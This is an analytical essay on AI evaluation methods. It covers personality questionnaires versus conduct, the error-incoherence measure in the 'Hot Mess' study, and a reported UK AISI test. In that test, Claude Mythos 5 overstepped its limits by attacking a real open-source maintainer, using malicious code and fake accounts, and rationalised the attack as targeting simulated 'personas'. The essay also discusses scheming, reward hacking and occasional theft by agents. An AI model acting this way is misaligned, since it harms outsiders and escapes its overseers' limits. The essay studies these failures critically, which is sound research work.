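The questionnaire separates personas well and unprompted models badly because the two studies have different sources of variance. Prompts for an extremely shy persona and an extremely outgoing one produce answers so far apart that a habit of choosing high numbers hardly matters. Unprompted models differed much less in the trait, and the habit accounted for most of the remaining variation in their answers. The 0.90 figure doesn't justify ranking chatbots by extraversion, because it is a within-model result and a ranking compares different models.

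### From answers to conduct

Even an unbiased questionnaire would be of little use to evaluators if the answers were unrelated to behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in 12 instruction-tuned models, and also gave the questionnaires to the base versions of six of them. Each model answered questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation 27 times, three times for each combination of three neutral system prompts and three temperatures (settings for how random the choice of words is).

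Tuning made the answers more open and agreeable and less neurotic. It also made them more stable, with significantly less variation in five of the six traits. (The paper interprets a coefficient of 1.48 for openness as a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations. In a logistic regression it means that one standard deviation more openness multiplies the odds that the answers came from a tuned model by about 4.4.)

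The 12 tuned models then completed tasks adapted from psychology. A card game measured risk-taking, a word-association test measured stereotyping, and moral dilemmas in which the user gave a contrary opinion measured sycophancy, the tendency to give way to other people's views. Factual questions on which the model stated its confidence twice provided two more measures, both of honesty. For each model and task, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects (multilevel) regression that predicted behavior from the self-reported traits and let the average level of that behavior differ by temperature and prompt.

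About 24% of the relations were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction that research on people would suggest, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only one model, Qwen3 235B, matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

This is good evidence that small fluctuations in a model's answers don't predict its conduct, but much weaker evidence that the model lacks traits. The questionnaire and the tasks ran in separate episodes. Once the model, prompt and temperature are fixed, two episodes are independent draws, so unusually cautious answers in one can't predict unusually cautious play in the other. Any correlation has to come from differences between settings, and the three neutral prompts differ little. A model that was cautious under all of them would show no correlation, like the lifelong believer in Rudnev's example. Another problem is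 that the expected directions come mostly from comparisons between people, while the regressions used variation within a model.

The persona experiment in the same paper avoids the first of these problems because it changed the prompt a great deal. Telling models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness but had weak and inconsistent effects on sycophancy. A persona with strong self-regulation changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

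In a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models more specific questions. For example, they asked whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this particular game, rather than whether it was generally cautious. They also varied whether the task followed in the same conversation, where the model had access to its earlier answers. The table gives the average within-model correlations between answers and behavior.

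| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questionnaire and the tasks were in the same conversation, Big Five scores had average correlations of no more than 0.07 with conduct on the first three tasks. The specific questions correlated with conduct much more strongly, but for sycophancy the correlation disappeared when the earlier answers were no longer in the model's context. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that those answers had primed the behaviour. The correlations for stereotyping were negative, meaning that stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped associations.

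The correlations behind these averages varied widely between models. Within the same conversation, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations.

The design also limits what the surviving correlations can show. Each model had 54 conditions per task, 27 with questions about one policy, such as avoiding losses, and 27 with questions about its opposite. The researchers scored conduct in the direction of whichever policy the questions covered. A correlation across separate conversations may therefore mostly reflect whether, of the two policies, the model more strongly endorses the one it follows. That would be worth knowing, but it is close to a single comparison per model and task, so the margins of error, which count 54 observations, would be too narrow.

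*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) examines whether the model that gives the most cautious questionnaire answers also behaves the most cautiously. Contreras wrote 300 items about habits that vary between language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. He used factor analysis to reduce the items to five scales. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of 300 replies.

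The models' questionnaire scores were very stable, with correlations of at least 0.965 across runs. But across models, the scores' correlation with the human ratings averaged 0.09 and was highest for verbosity, at 0.40. For guardedness, the trait with the most reliable average human ratings, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6's questionnaire score for guardedness was far below the average model's, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

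With 25 models, the 95% interval around a single correlation near zero extends about 0.4 in each direction, so a moderate relation for one trait remains possible. The average correlation across all five traits is more precise, with an upper limit of 0.18. Noise in the human ratings weakens the correlations, but not enough to explain values this low, since the ratings for every scale were reliable enough to show a correlation of at least 0.55.

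Contreras also had language models rate the replies. On responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to the user, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with these ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. An evaluator who checked the questionnaire against AI judges alone would have thought it worked.

### Trait, state and error

Psychologists have a standard way to describe behaviour that is partly stable and partly not. Latent state–trait theory splits the score of person $u$ in context $c$ into three parts:

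$$\psi_{u,c} = \tau_u + \sigma_{u,c} + \epsilon_{u,c}.$$

The trait $\tau_u$ stays the same across contexts, the state $\sigma_{u,c}$ is specific to person $u$ in context $c$, and $\epsilon_{u,c}$ is measurement error. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) applied this split to 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, each of whom contributed three posts from different discussion communities. Software extracted features from each post in two ways, and GPT-4o then filled in questionnaires as if it were the post's author, which gave scores on 26 scales. With users as the groups, the intraclass correlation averaged 0.26 for one extraction method and 0.28 for the other. The researchers conclude that 72 to 74% of the variance lies within persons and call it "state".

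That share includes measurement error, which the researchers can't separate from real changes of mood because they have only one post per user in each community. To do so, they would need at least two posts by the same user in the same context.

The error is probably large. Scores on the same scale from the two methods had an average correlation of only 0.06. If both methods captured the same stable traits, those traits alone would produce a correlation of about 0.27. So even much of the variation attributed to traits may come from the method, for example from how it responds to an author's habitual vocabulary. Harry and colleagues reply that the two methods agree well on the shape of a post's profile across all the scales (an average correlation of 0.71). But two unrelated posts could agree that well if most profiles have a similar shape, which is likely when some scales run from 1 to 5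 and others from −1 to 7. The study suggests that a single post is a poor guide to a person's traits. It can't show how much of the variation comes from context, and its figure describes human writing, not the behaviour of language models.

A large within-person share of variance doesn't rule out traits if a trait is a distribution of states. The psychologist William Fleeson proposed this view in 2001 as the density distribution model. *PTCBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how context shifts models' trait scores, counts it among the foundations of the field. An extravert is sometimes quiet and an introvert sometimes talkative, so their distributions overlap, but the extravert's is centred higher and stays there from month to month.

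Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave personality questionnaires repeatedly to language models and to people, and found that the models' scores fluctuated significantly more. Rewording the items also changed the models' answers. The researchers therefore describe a model's personality as "distributed" and driven by its input. This is compatible with the high stability that Contreras found, since he averaged many runs of each model under one fixed set of instructions, and an average can stay nearly constant while single runs fluctuate.

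A distribution of scores describes a model better than a single score does, but it depends on the situations in the test. People largely choose their own situations, so an extravert's distribution partly reflects the parties she decides to attend, whereas the spread of a model's scores depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator picks. A test meant to forecast how a model will behave in use should include each kind of prompt about as often as users and developers write it.

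### When the persona is part of the product

Defenders of personality tests can give a practical answer to much of this criticism. Companies deploy models with system prompts that request a character, and users interact with that character. If a prompt reliably changes a model's behaviour, it matters little to users whether the unprompted model has the trait. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge), Serapio-García defends his method as a way to test how well an evaluation predicts real behaviour, and says that models' ability to change the personality they mimic raises safety concerns. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, add that models acquire something like traits from their training text, and that these can influence what the models do in applications.

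The practical argument is partly right, because a trait can belong to the whole system, including its prompt. The posts written under persona prompts are evidence that the system's writing style will follow the request. The evidence that its other behavior will follow is weaker, since personas barely affected sycophancy or risk-taking in Han and colleagues' experiments. Kocielnik and colleagues gave models 30 varied character descriptions, which mostly made self-reports more consistent between conversations. Nine models had no positive correlation across conversations, and the personas did not produce one in any of them. A company that asks for a careful financial adviser may get one that describes itself as careful but takes the same risks as before. The company would have to test the adviser's decisions, and a questionnaire can't replace that test until someone has shown that it predicts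 those decisions.

### Data that would separate the model from the prompt

An evaluator can do what the Reddit study could not, which is to repeat exactly the same context. If several models answer under the same set of prompts, several times each, the score of model $i$ under prompt $j$ in repetition $k$ splits into

$$x_{ijk} = \mu + T_i + P_j + S_{ij} + e_{ijk}.$$

$T_i$ is how far model $i$'s average over the prompts lies from the overall average $\mu$, and it corresponds to the trait. $P_j$ is the effect that prompt $j$ has on all models, and $S_{ij}$ is model $i$'s particular reaction to that prompt. Together they correspond to the state. $e_{ijk}$ is the variation between repetitions, which corresponds to the error. The creativity study by Haase and colleagues used the same components and found that models and prompts both accounted for large shares of the variance. The evaluator also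 needs to measure conduct in separate conversations and split that measure in the same way.

Invented results for two models show why both the models and the prompts have to vary.

| Prompt | Model A: extraversion score | Model A: talkative replies | Model B: extraversion score | Model B: talkative replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy persona | 1.5 | 10% | 2.0 | 5% |
| No persona | 3.0 | 40% | 3.5 | 35% |
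| Outgoing persona | 4.5 | 70% | 5.0 | 65% |

Within each model, questionnaire scores perfectly predict conduct across the prompts, and the correlation across all six pairs is 0.95. But under every prompt, model B scores higher than model A and is less talkative. The questionnaire is therefore an excellent guide to the persona, but it would mislead anyone using it to choose between the models.

The correlation between the $P$ terms for answers and for conduct reflects the prompt's effect. Evidence for a model's trait has to come from the correlation between the $T$ terms, and estimating that correlation requires many models. Even with no noise in the averages, a study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 to detect one of 0.3. Several sizes of one model family would provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.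 The prompts should include one with no persona, because many people use models that way. The questionnaire should have as many reversed statements as direct ones, because otherwise a model's tendency to choose high numbers would be included in $T$ and could not be distinguished from a trait.

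## Reasoning length and inconsistent errors

An average such as $T$ doesn't show how much a model's behaviour varies from one episode to the next, and that variation may matter as much for safety as the average does. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems that fail will consistently pursue an aim their developers didn't intend or behave inconsistently. A system with a stable wrong aim could work towards it over many episodes, whereas an inconsistent one would cause accidents, which can be serious but wouldn't serve a consistent aim.

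The study came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. Its main finding is that the longer models reason, the less consistent their errors become. The paper examines this relation at several levels, and the direction differs across them.

### Variance as a share of error

Suppose a model answers one multiple-choice question many times, and A is correct. Write each answer as a list of zeros with a single 1, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0). The error of an answer is its squared distance from the correct list, which is 0 for A and 2 for anything else. If $y$ is the correct list, $f$ one answer and $\bar f$ the average of all the answers, the average error splits into two parts:

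$$\text{error} = \underbrace{\lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\text{average of }\lVert f-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the truth, and variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. The table shows error incoherence for four invented questions with ten answers each.

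| Answers | Accuracy | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 B | 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 A, 6 B | 40% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| 4 A, 2 B, 2 C, 2 D | 40% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| 9 A, 1 B | 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

For a set of questions, the ratio is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. For these four, it is 1.38/4.6 = 0.30, because the question that the model always gets wrong has the largest error and so has the most weight.

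On the two questions with 40% accuracy, scattered mistakes give a higher error incoherence than repeated ones, as intended. But accuracy also affects the measure, so a high value does not mean that the errors are random. When all of a model's mistakes on a question fall on the same wrong option, error incoherence equals accuracy. A model that wrongly picks B in one answer out of ten and is otherwise correct therefore scores 0.9, while a model that guesses at random among the four options scores 0.5.

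For multiple-choice questions, the paper mainly reports a version that uses logarithms (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) instead of squares. The researchers found qualitatively similar results with both.

### Thirty samples per question

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. All of these can write out their reasoning before they answer, and reasoning length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) they produce. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (a general-knowledge test), and SWE-bench, in which agents fix bugs in real software. On SWE-bench, length is the number of actions, and the error depends on how many of the software's automatic tests still fail. The researchers also asked the models about their attitudes, for example to being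 switched off.

The researchers took at least 30 samples per question, where each sample is one episode. To check that 30 were enough, they drew 100 samples per question from o3-mini on GPQA. The averages over all questions stabilized at around 30 samples, but estimates for a single question may need more.

On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples are three answers to each of ten prompts, which contain the same question after different worked examples. Their variance therefore combines the effect of the prompt with chance, which the creativity study separated. A model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt could still look inconsistent if the examples influenced its answers.

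### One relation at four levels

| What varies | Comparison | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Question | questions with longer or shorter average reasoning | higher with longer reasoning |
| Sample | samples above or below the median length for the same question | higher in the longer half |
| Setting | larger or smaller reasoning budgets | slightly lower with a larger budget, except for Sonnet 4 |
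| Model | larger or smaller models of one family | lower on easy questions, level or higher on the hardest |

Across questions, models reason longer about harder ones, and their accuracy falls as the average length rises. Difficulty could therefore explain the whole relation between reasoning length and inconsistent errors, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting questions by length also sorts them by difficulty. The relation is still useful for prediction. It appeared on science questions, coding tasks and attitude questions, although for the multiple-choice attitude questions the researchers left out the sets that showed no noticeable trend. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every sample of one question about being disconnected, which the researchers chose for its high variance.

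To control for difficulty, the researchers split each question's samples at their median length. The longer half had much higher error incoherence, with about the same accuracy. This split can't show that the extra reasoning caused the incoherence, as the researchers' description of it as natural overthinking suggests. The model produces the length as it works, and whatever makes a sample long may also make its answer unpredictable.

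In an invented example, a question has a tempting wrong option, B. In 15 of 30 samples, the model settles quickly on an answer, choosing the right one nine times and B six times. In the other 15, it finds a problem with B and keeps reasoning. It reaches the right answer nine times and guesses six times, choosing B, C and D twice each. Accuracy is 60% in both halves, but error incoherence is 0.60 in the short half and 0.73 in the long half. Both the extra length and the scatter came from the model running into difficulty. The length did not cause the scatter, and stopping the model sooner would only make it guess sooner. The question itself could have a similar effect if a short argument can lead to only one wrong option and a long one can lead to several.

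If episodes are sorted by something they produced, such as the length of their reasoning, a correlation with failure doesn't show that length caused the failure. Similarly, patients who stay longest in hospital are more likely to die, but sending them home earlier wouldn't save them. Coding agents seem to show the same pattern. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) reports that Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 all used far more input tokens in failed runs than in successful ones, and suggests that they lack a good way to stop early. Harder tasks may explain some of that difference, but failed attempts also lengthen a run, because an agent whose first fix doesn't work will usually try another.

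Another weakness of the GPQA split is that it compares samples of the same question whose prompts can contain different worked examples. If some examples lead to longer reasoning, the longer and shorter halves will contain different mixtures of prompts. SWE-bench doesn't have this problem, and its longer half was also less consistent.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) makes a stronger causal claim from similar data. It uses a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, and finds 515 combinations of model and task with both successes and failures. Differences between models or tasks can't explain the mixed outcomes within a combination. The paper calls this a natural experiment and concludes that agents fail because they stray from the usual set of tools. But the tools were not randomly assigned. If a search returns a useless page, the agent may switch to an unusual tool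 and still fail, even if the switch improved its chances.

A reasoning budget is a setting for roughly how much a model should think. The researchers choose it before the episode begins, so events within the episode can't influence it. This is the only one of the four comparisons in which they deliberately changed how long a given model reasoned. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, which probably means two out of three, since the appendix lists budgets for only three models. The companies don't publish how budgets work, so Hägele and colleagues can only guess that a larger budget gives a model more chances to notice and correct its mistakes.

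The results for budgets and for samples can both be true of one model. At any given budget, the samples in which the model has difficulty are longer, and their answers are less consistent. Raising the budget lengthens all samples, including those in which the model had no difficulty, and makes answers slightly more consistent.

On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Gemma 3 behaved similarly, but Llama 3 did not show the rise on hard questions.

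Improved accuracy alone can make error incoherence fall or rise. On ten easy questions, a small model might get nine right in 90% of samples, otherwise choosing the same wrong option, and always fail the tenth, perhaps because the answer key is wrong. Its error incoherence is 1.62/3.8, or 0.43. A larger model that always gets the nine right and still fails the tenth scores 0. On ten hard questions, the small model might always pick the same wrong option and score 0. If the larger model gets each of them right in 40% of samples and otherwise picks that same option, it scores 0.4. The larger model is more accurate on both sets, but the way it chooses among wrong answers hasn't changed.

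### Lengthening the reasoning on purpose

A later experiment tested reasoning more directly by using Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gave the models with 8 and 32 billion parameters the problems from five benchmarks in both modes and sampled eight answers to each problem.

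Althoubi looked only at the wrong answers and calculated how often two of them agree. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a problem, $n_a$ of which are the particular answer $a$, the probability that two randomly chosen ones coincide is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

$C$ is 1 for the invented question with four correct answers and six Bs, and 0.2 for the one with two each of B, C and D. Unlike error incoherence, $C$ doesn't rise just because a model makes the same mistake less often, so it is a better guide to whether the model tends to fail in the same way.

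Turning on reasoning raised $C$ in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, by a median of 0.13. On GPQA, the smaller model's value rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, which left fewer and different problems to compare. But when Althoubi kept only problems that a model had got wrong at least twice in both modes, $C$ still rose in all nine combinations with enough data. Only two models were tested, so the ten results are not fully independent, and many of the individual differences are too uncertain to be conclusive on their own.

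These results seem to contradict the main finding of the Hot Mess study, that longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors. They are easier to reconcile with its finding that larger reasoning budgets made errors slightly more consistent. Other ways of adding reasoning have the opposite effect. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) kept mid-sized models reasoning by prompting them to wait and think again. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the answers became more varied. As Althoubi points out, forcing a model to continue past the point where it would normally stop is different from letting it reason at all.

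So the effect of reasoning length depends on how the reasoning is made longer, and a developer can't use the correlation among samples of one question to predict what a higher budget will do. Length also doesn't reliably distinguish kinds of failure. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) sorted 23 combinations of model and benchmark by when signs of uncertainty best predicted a wrong answer. In 14, the early part of the reasoning was most informative, which the paper interprets as early commitment to a mistake. In the other nine, the uncertainty lasted to the end. Reasoning lengths did not differ systematically between the two groups, though most of the 14 classifications were weak.

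### Newer agents

More recent models can be both more accurate and more consistent in their failures. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions ten times each, using tools to search for and read documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate, at 81.5%, and used the fewest different sequences of actions. It made 61% of its errors on questions where it used at most two different sequences in ten attempts, compared with 25% for the older Llama 3.1 70B. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but this comparison doesn't support the idea that better models fail more erratically.

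Voting is another test of how consistent errors are. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts. If most of an agent's failures were scattered around the right answer, taking the most common of several answers should help a lot. In Mehta's data, a vote among three attempts added between 0.1 and 2 percentage points. Mehta attributes this small gain to early mistakes, since one wrong action early in an episode often commits the agent to a wrong answer.

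In 52 cases on the hardest questions, the agents consistently gave answers that were scored as wrong, but about 30% of these answers were correct, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". In the Hot Mess study, a mistake in the answer key would count as bias, just as a model consistently pursuing the wrong goal would.

### Samples of a model and samples of a training method

Textbooks usually define bias and variance over repeated training. A researcher trains many models on different random samples of data, or with different training seeds, and measures how much their predictions vary. Hägele and colleagues explicitly depart from this definition by keeping each model fixed and varying the prompt and the sampling seed.

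The two definitions can give opposite results. Suppose a developer trains nine models with the same recipe but different training seeds. On some question, three always answer B, three always answer C and three always answer D. Each model has an error incoherence of 0, so testing only one of them would reveal a perfectly systematic error. Across training seeds, however, the errors are scattered as widely as possible. The Hot Mess study can therefore show how consistently a released model fails, but not whether a training method reliably leads to a particular wrong aim. Its comparison of model sizes has the same limit, because each size of Qwen3 is a single released model.

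In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained their own small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, and the researchers infer that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. RobertM objects to this inference in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that the small networks miss the target because they lack the ability to reach it, not because they learned a different objective. The objection seems right. Every example the networks saw pointed towards the correct target, so they had little opportunity to learn a wrong one.

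### From benchmark errors to future systems

Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about badly chosen training goals and about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training measures success.

RobertM argues that the paper and its blog post use "incoherence" in a technical sense while relying on its everyday meaning, exaggerate the results for model size, and draw conclusions about superintelligent systems that the experiments can't support. In the comments on that post, one of the paper's authors agreed that the term had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications, and suggested the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised blog post by Hägele and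 colleagues uses the term "error incoherence", says its relation to model intelligence is inconsistent, and calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence".

The researchers kept their forecast. In another reply in the same discussion, they argue that measured trends have often held from small models to much larger ones, and are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments. That is a fair defence of measuring trends, but the study found no consistent trend with model size to extend. The trend with length is much more robust, and the researchers expect more powerful systems to take on longer and harder tasks. But a task that was hard for a model in 2025 may be easy for its successors, and larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. The forecast therefore depends on people continuing to give AI systems tasks at the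 limit of their ability.

A bigger problem is that the benchmarks give models little opportunity to pursue a wrong aim. A model that always chooses B on a chemistry question, for example, probably has a misconception about chemistry. As a commenter on RobertM's post observes, harder tasks lead to more mistakes but give no reason for more deliberate misbehaviour, so we would expect the share of error due to variance to rise anyway. In partial defence, another commenter argues that if powerful systems tended to become very good at pursuing the wrong objective, their failures should be consistent, so inconsistent failures count against that view. The same commenter considers this extremely weak evidence, which seems about right.

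The measure can also give a reassuring value to a dangerous system. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why that should be comforting. An author replied that this would be a much better position, because no unintended goal would be consistent between copies of the model or over time. This does not follow. Suppose an agent does its job correctly in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and tries to steal money in the other one. Its error incoherence on that task is 0.999, yet each theft could involve hundreds of well-planned steps, and every copy of the model would have the same aim. Variance between episodes is not evidence of confusion within an episode, which the authors acknowledge they did not study.

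The paper also says that a deceptive schemer, a system that hides a wrong aim until it can act on it, would show up as bias. This holds if the system acts in most samples of some task in the test. If it acts only occasionally, most of its error counts as variance, and if the test never gives it an opportunity to act, there is no error to split into bias and variance.

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, suggests experiments that would reveal more about the causes of errors. An agent may forget a warning it read earlier, fail to look for information it needed, or understand the situation and do the wrong thing anyway. Repeating the warning just before the decision should prevent the first failure, and prompting the agent to ask for more information should prevent the second. The author predicts that forgetting explains most of the incoherence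 in long episodes, but gives no data.

Evaluators could combine these interventions with Althoubi's measure. They would run an agent many times on a task where it sometimes misbehaves, set the reasoning budget at random before each episode, and record what each act of misbehaviour was meant to achieve. Acts that mostly served the same end and continued after the reminders would be evidence of a stable wrong aim, even if they were rare.

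## Claude Mythos 5 in a UK security test: stated beliefs and conduct

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept it, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed. The model had called its targets "personas", as if the evaluators had made them up. An obvious explanation is that it attacked them because it believed they weren't real. In August the Institute was still unsure how far the model had believed the scenario was fictional, so its researchers replayed the episode hundreds of times with different facts.

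The task was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Any rate from this test therefore applies to Mythos 5 under those conditions, not to the product customers use.

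### Nine runs and seventeen actions

The Institute ran its challenges 122 times with seven models. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs, according to an Institute statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. The Institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

The run is a better unit of analysis than the individual action, because actions within a run are not independent. For example, a model that has set up a false identity in one step is likely to use it in the next. Mythos 5 went outside its limits in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 35%).

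The choice of unit also affects the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which took the other two actions, both in a single run out of 35. If the two models were equally prone to this behaviour, Mythos 5 would still look worse by at least this much about 1.7% of the time by chance. Treating the 19 actions as independent would lower that figure to 0.16%, overstating the evidence about tenfold.

Even the interval for runs covers only the random variation from repeating the same two challenges. In some runs, faulty instructions prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with this fault. The rate might have been very different with two other challenges that had a working solution in every run.

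### Beliefs voiced during an attack

Finding "the target is simulated" in the transcript of an attack doesn't show that this belief led to the attack. The model may write the same thing just as often when it doesn't attack.

A third factor could also have caused both the attack and the belief. In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. A model that has run out of legitimate options has reason to look for illegitimate ones and to speculate about what the challenge's designers intended.

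Finally, the model may choose the attack first and justify it afterwards, as people also do. A transcript containing both the plan and the excuse may not show which came first, particularly when the model's stated beliefs keep changing. In a later set of simulated challenges, Mythos 5 and other models often said in one part of a transcript that the services they were using were real and in another that they were simulated. Scoring such a transcript as "believed it was simulated: yes" doesn't record the order of events.

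### Replaying the episode with different facts

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during long tasks it occasionally replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary and continues from there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then let the model continue. Another AI system made up plausible results for the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

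The researchers replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones in every version, then added up to 16 clarifications. One stated that an attack would have consequences for real people, another that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and others removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation. For each model, they ran 25 replays with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16, for a total of 225. They also used the same edited summaries to ask the model direct questions instead of letting it continue.

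Because the researchers chose the number of clarifications, neither the difficulty of the task nor anything the model had done earlier can explain a difference between the versions. This makes a replay much stronger evidence about causes than any correlation among the original transcripts. (It is not quite a test of a single changed fact, since most versions combined several clarifications picked at random.)

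With about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. "Continued" includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one, so it may not have tried to deliver malicious code every time.

The overlap between two published rates is usually uncertain, as it was for the census totals, but here one of the rates is 100%. Mythos 5 would therefore have attacked in every case where it would have said that the attack was harmful, however many there were.

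The researchers then added a section to the summary repeating that the maintainer was real and out of scope, and ordering the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 replays (12%, interval about 4 to 30%). They find this concerning, and it is, but the fall from 25 to three is just as informative. The summary already contained the facts, so the drop probably came from the order. Mythos 5 responded far more to an explicit prohibition than to facts that implied it should stop.

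Other models showed a similar gap between answers and conduct. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and slight or absent in the rest.

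A less sinister explanation for the gap is that some models may give the right answer when asked about harm but fail to consider it while carrying out a task. The answers and the attacks come from separate continuations of the same summary, so a model had not just been asked about harm when it attacked. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of attacking transcripts in the replays contain any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. However, this can't fully explain Mythos 5's behavior. The system card Anthropic published with the model mentions reckless or destructive actions in the service of users' goals, and states that analyses of the model's internals indicate it "is aware that these actions are transgressive" as it takes them.

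Evaluators could test this by asking the model about harm just before the decisive step, then letting it continue in the same conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues found that, in some cases, questionnaire answers predicted conduct only when the answers stayed in the conversation, so asking might well reduce the attacks.

### The belief grew as the attack went on

In another experiment, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications. The longer the attack lasted, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the challenge.

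The stated belief became more common even though the evidence, if anything, weighed against it. To see whether signs of a simulation could have justified the increase, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read the results of the model's actions, without its reasoning. In 18 of the 25 replays, Opus 5 judged that the results were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that they were evidence of nothing in six replays and favoured a link in one.

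Belief and attacking rise together over the turns of these replays, which could suggest that the belief drives the attack. The clarifications make it unlikely that the belief fully explains the attack, because Mythos 5 continued even from starting points where it tended to say that the harm would be real. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions depend partly on whether they would allow it to finish the task.

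They also collected 15 types of argument they considered clearly invalid and counted them in the models' answers. A common one was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so its maintainer must be an AI agent, although many human programmers have such files. Another was that a proper exercise would never authorise attacks on strangers, so the target couldn't be a stranger. This assumes that the exercise had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models. Every invalid argument in the data supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

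That one-sidedness is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it looks. The maintainer was real, so a model with a general tendency to mistake real things for simulations would make the same errors. To tell the two explanations apart, evaluators would need a case in which the model can finish its task only if something is real. Motivated reasoning should then produce bad arguments that the thing is real, while a general tendency should still produce bad arguments that it is fake. The increase over the course of an attack is harder to explain by a general tendency, which makes motivated reasoning more plausible.

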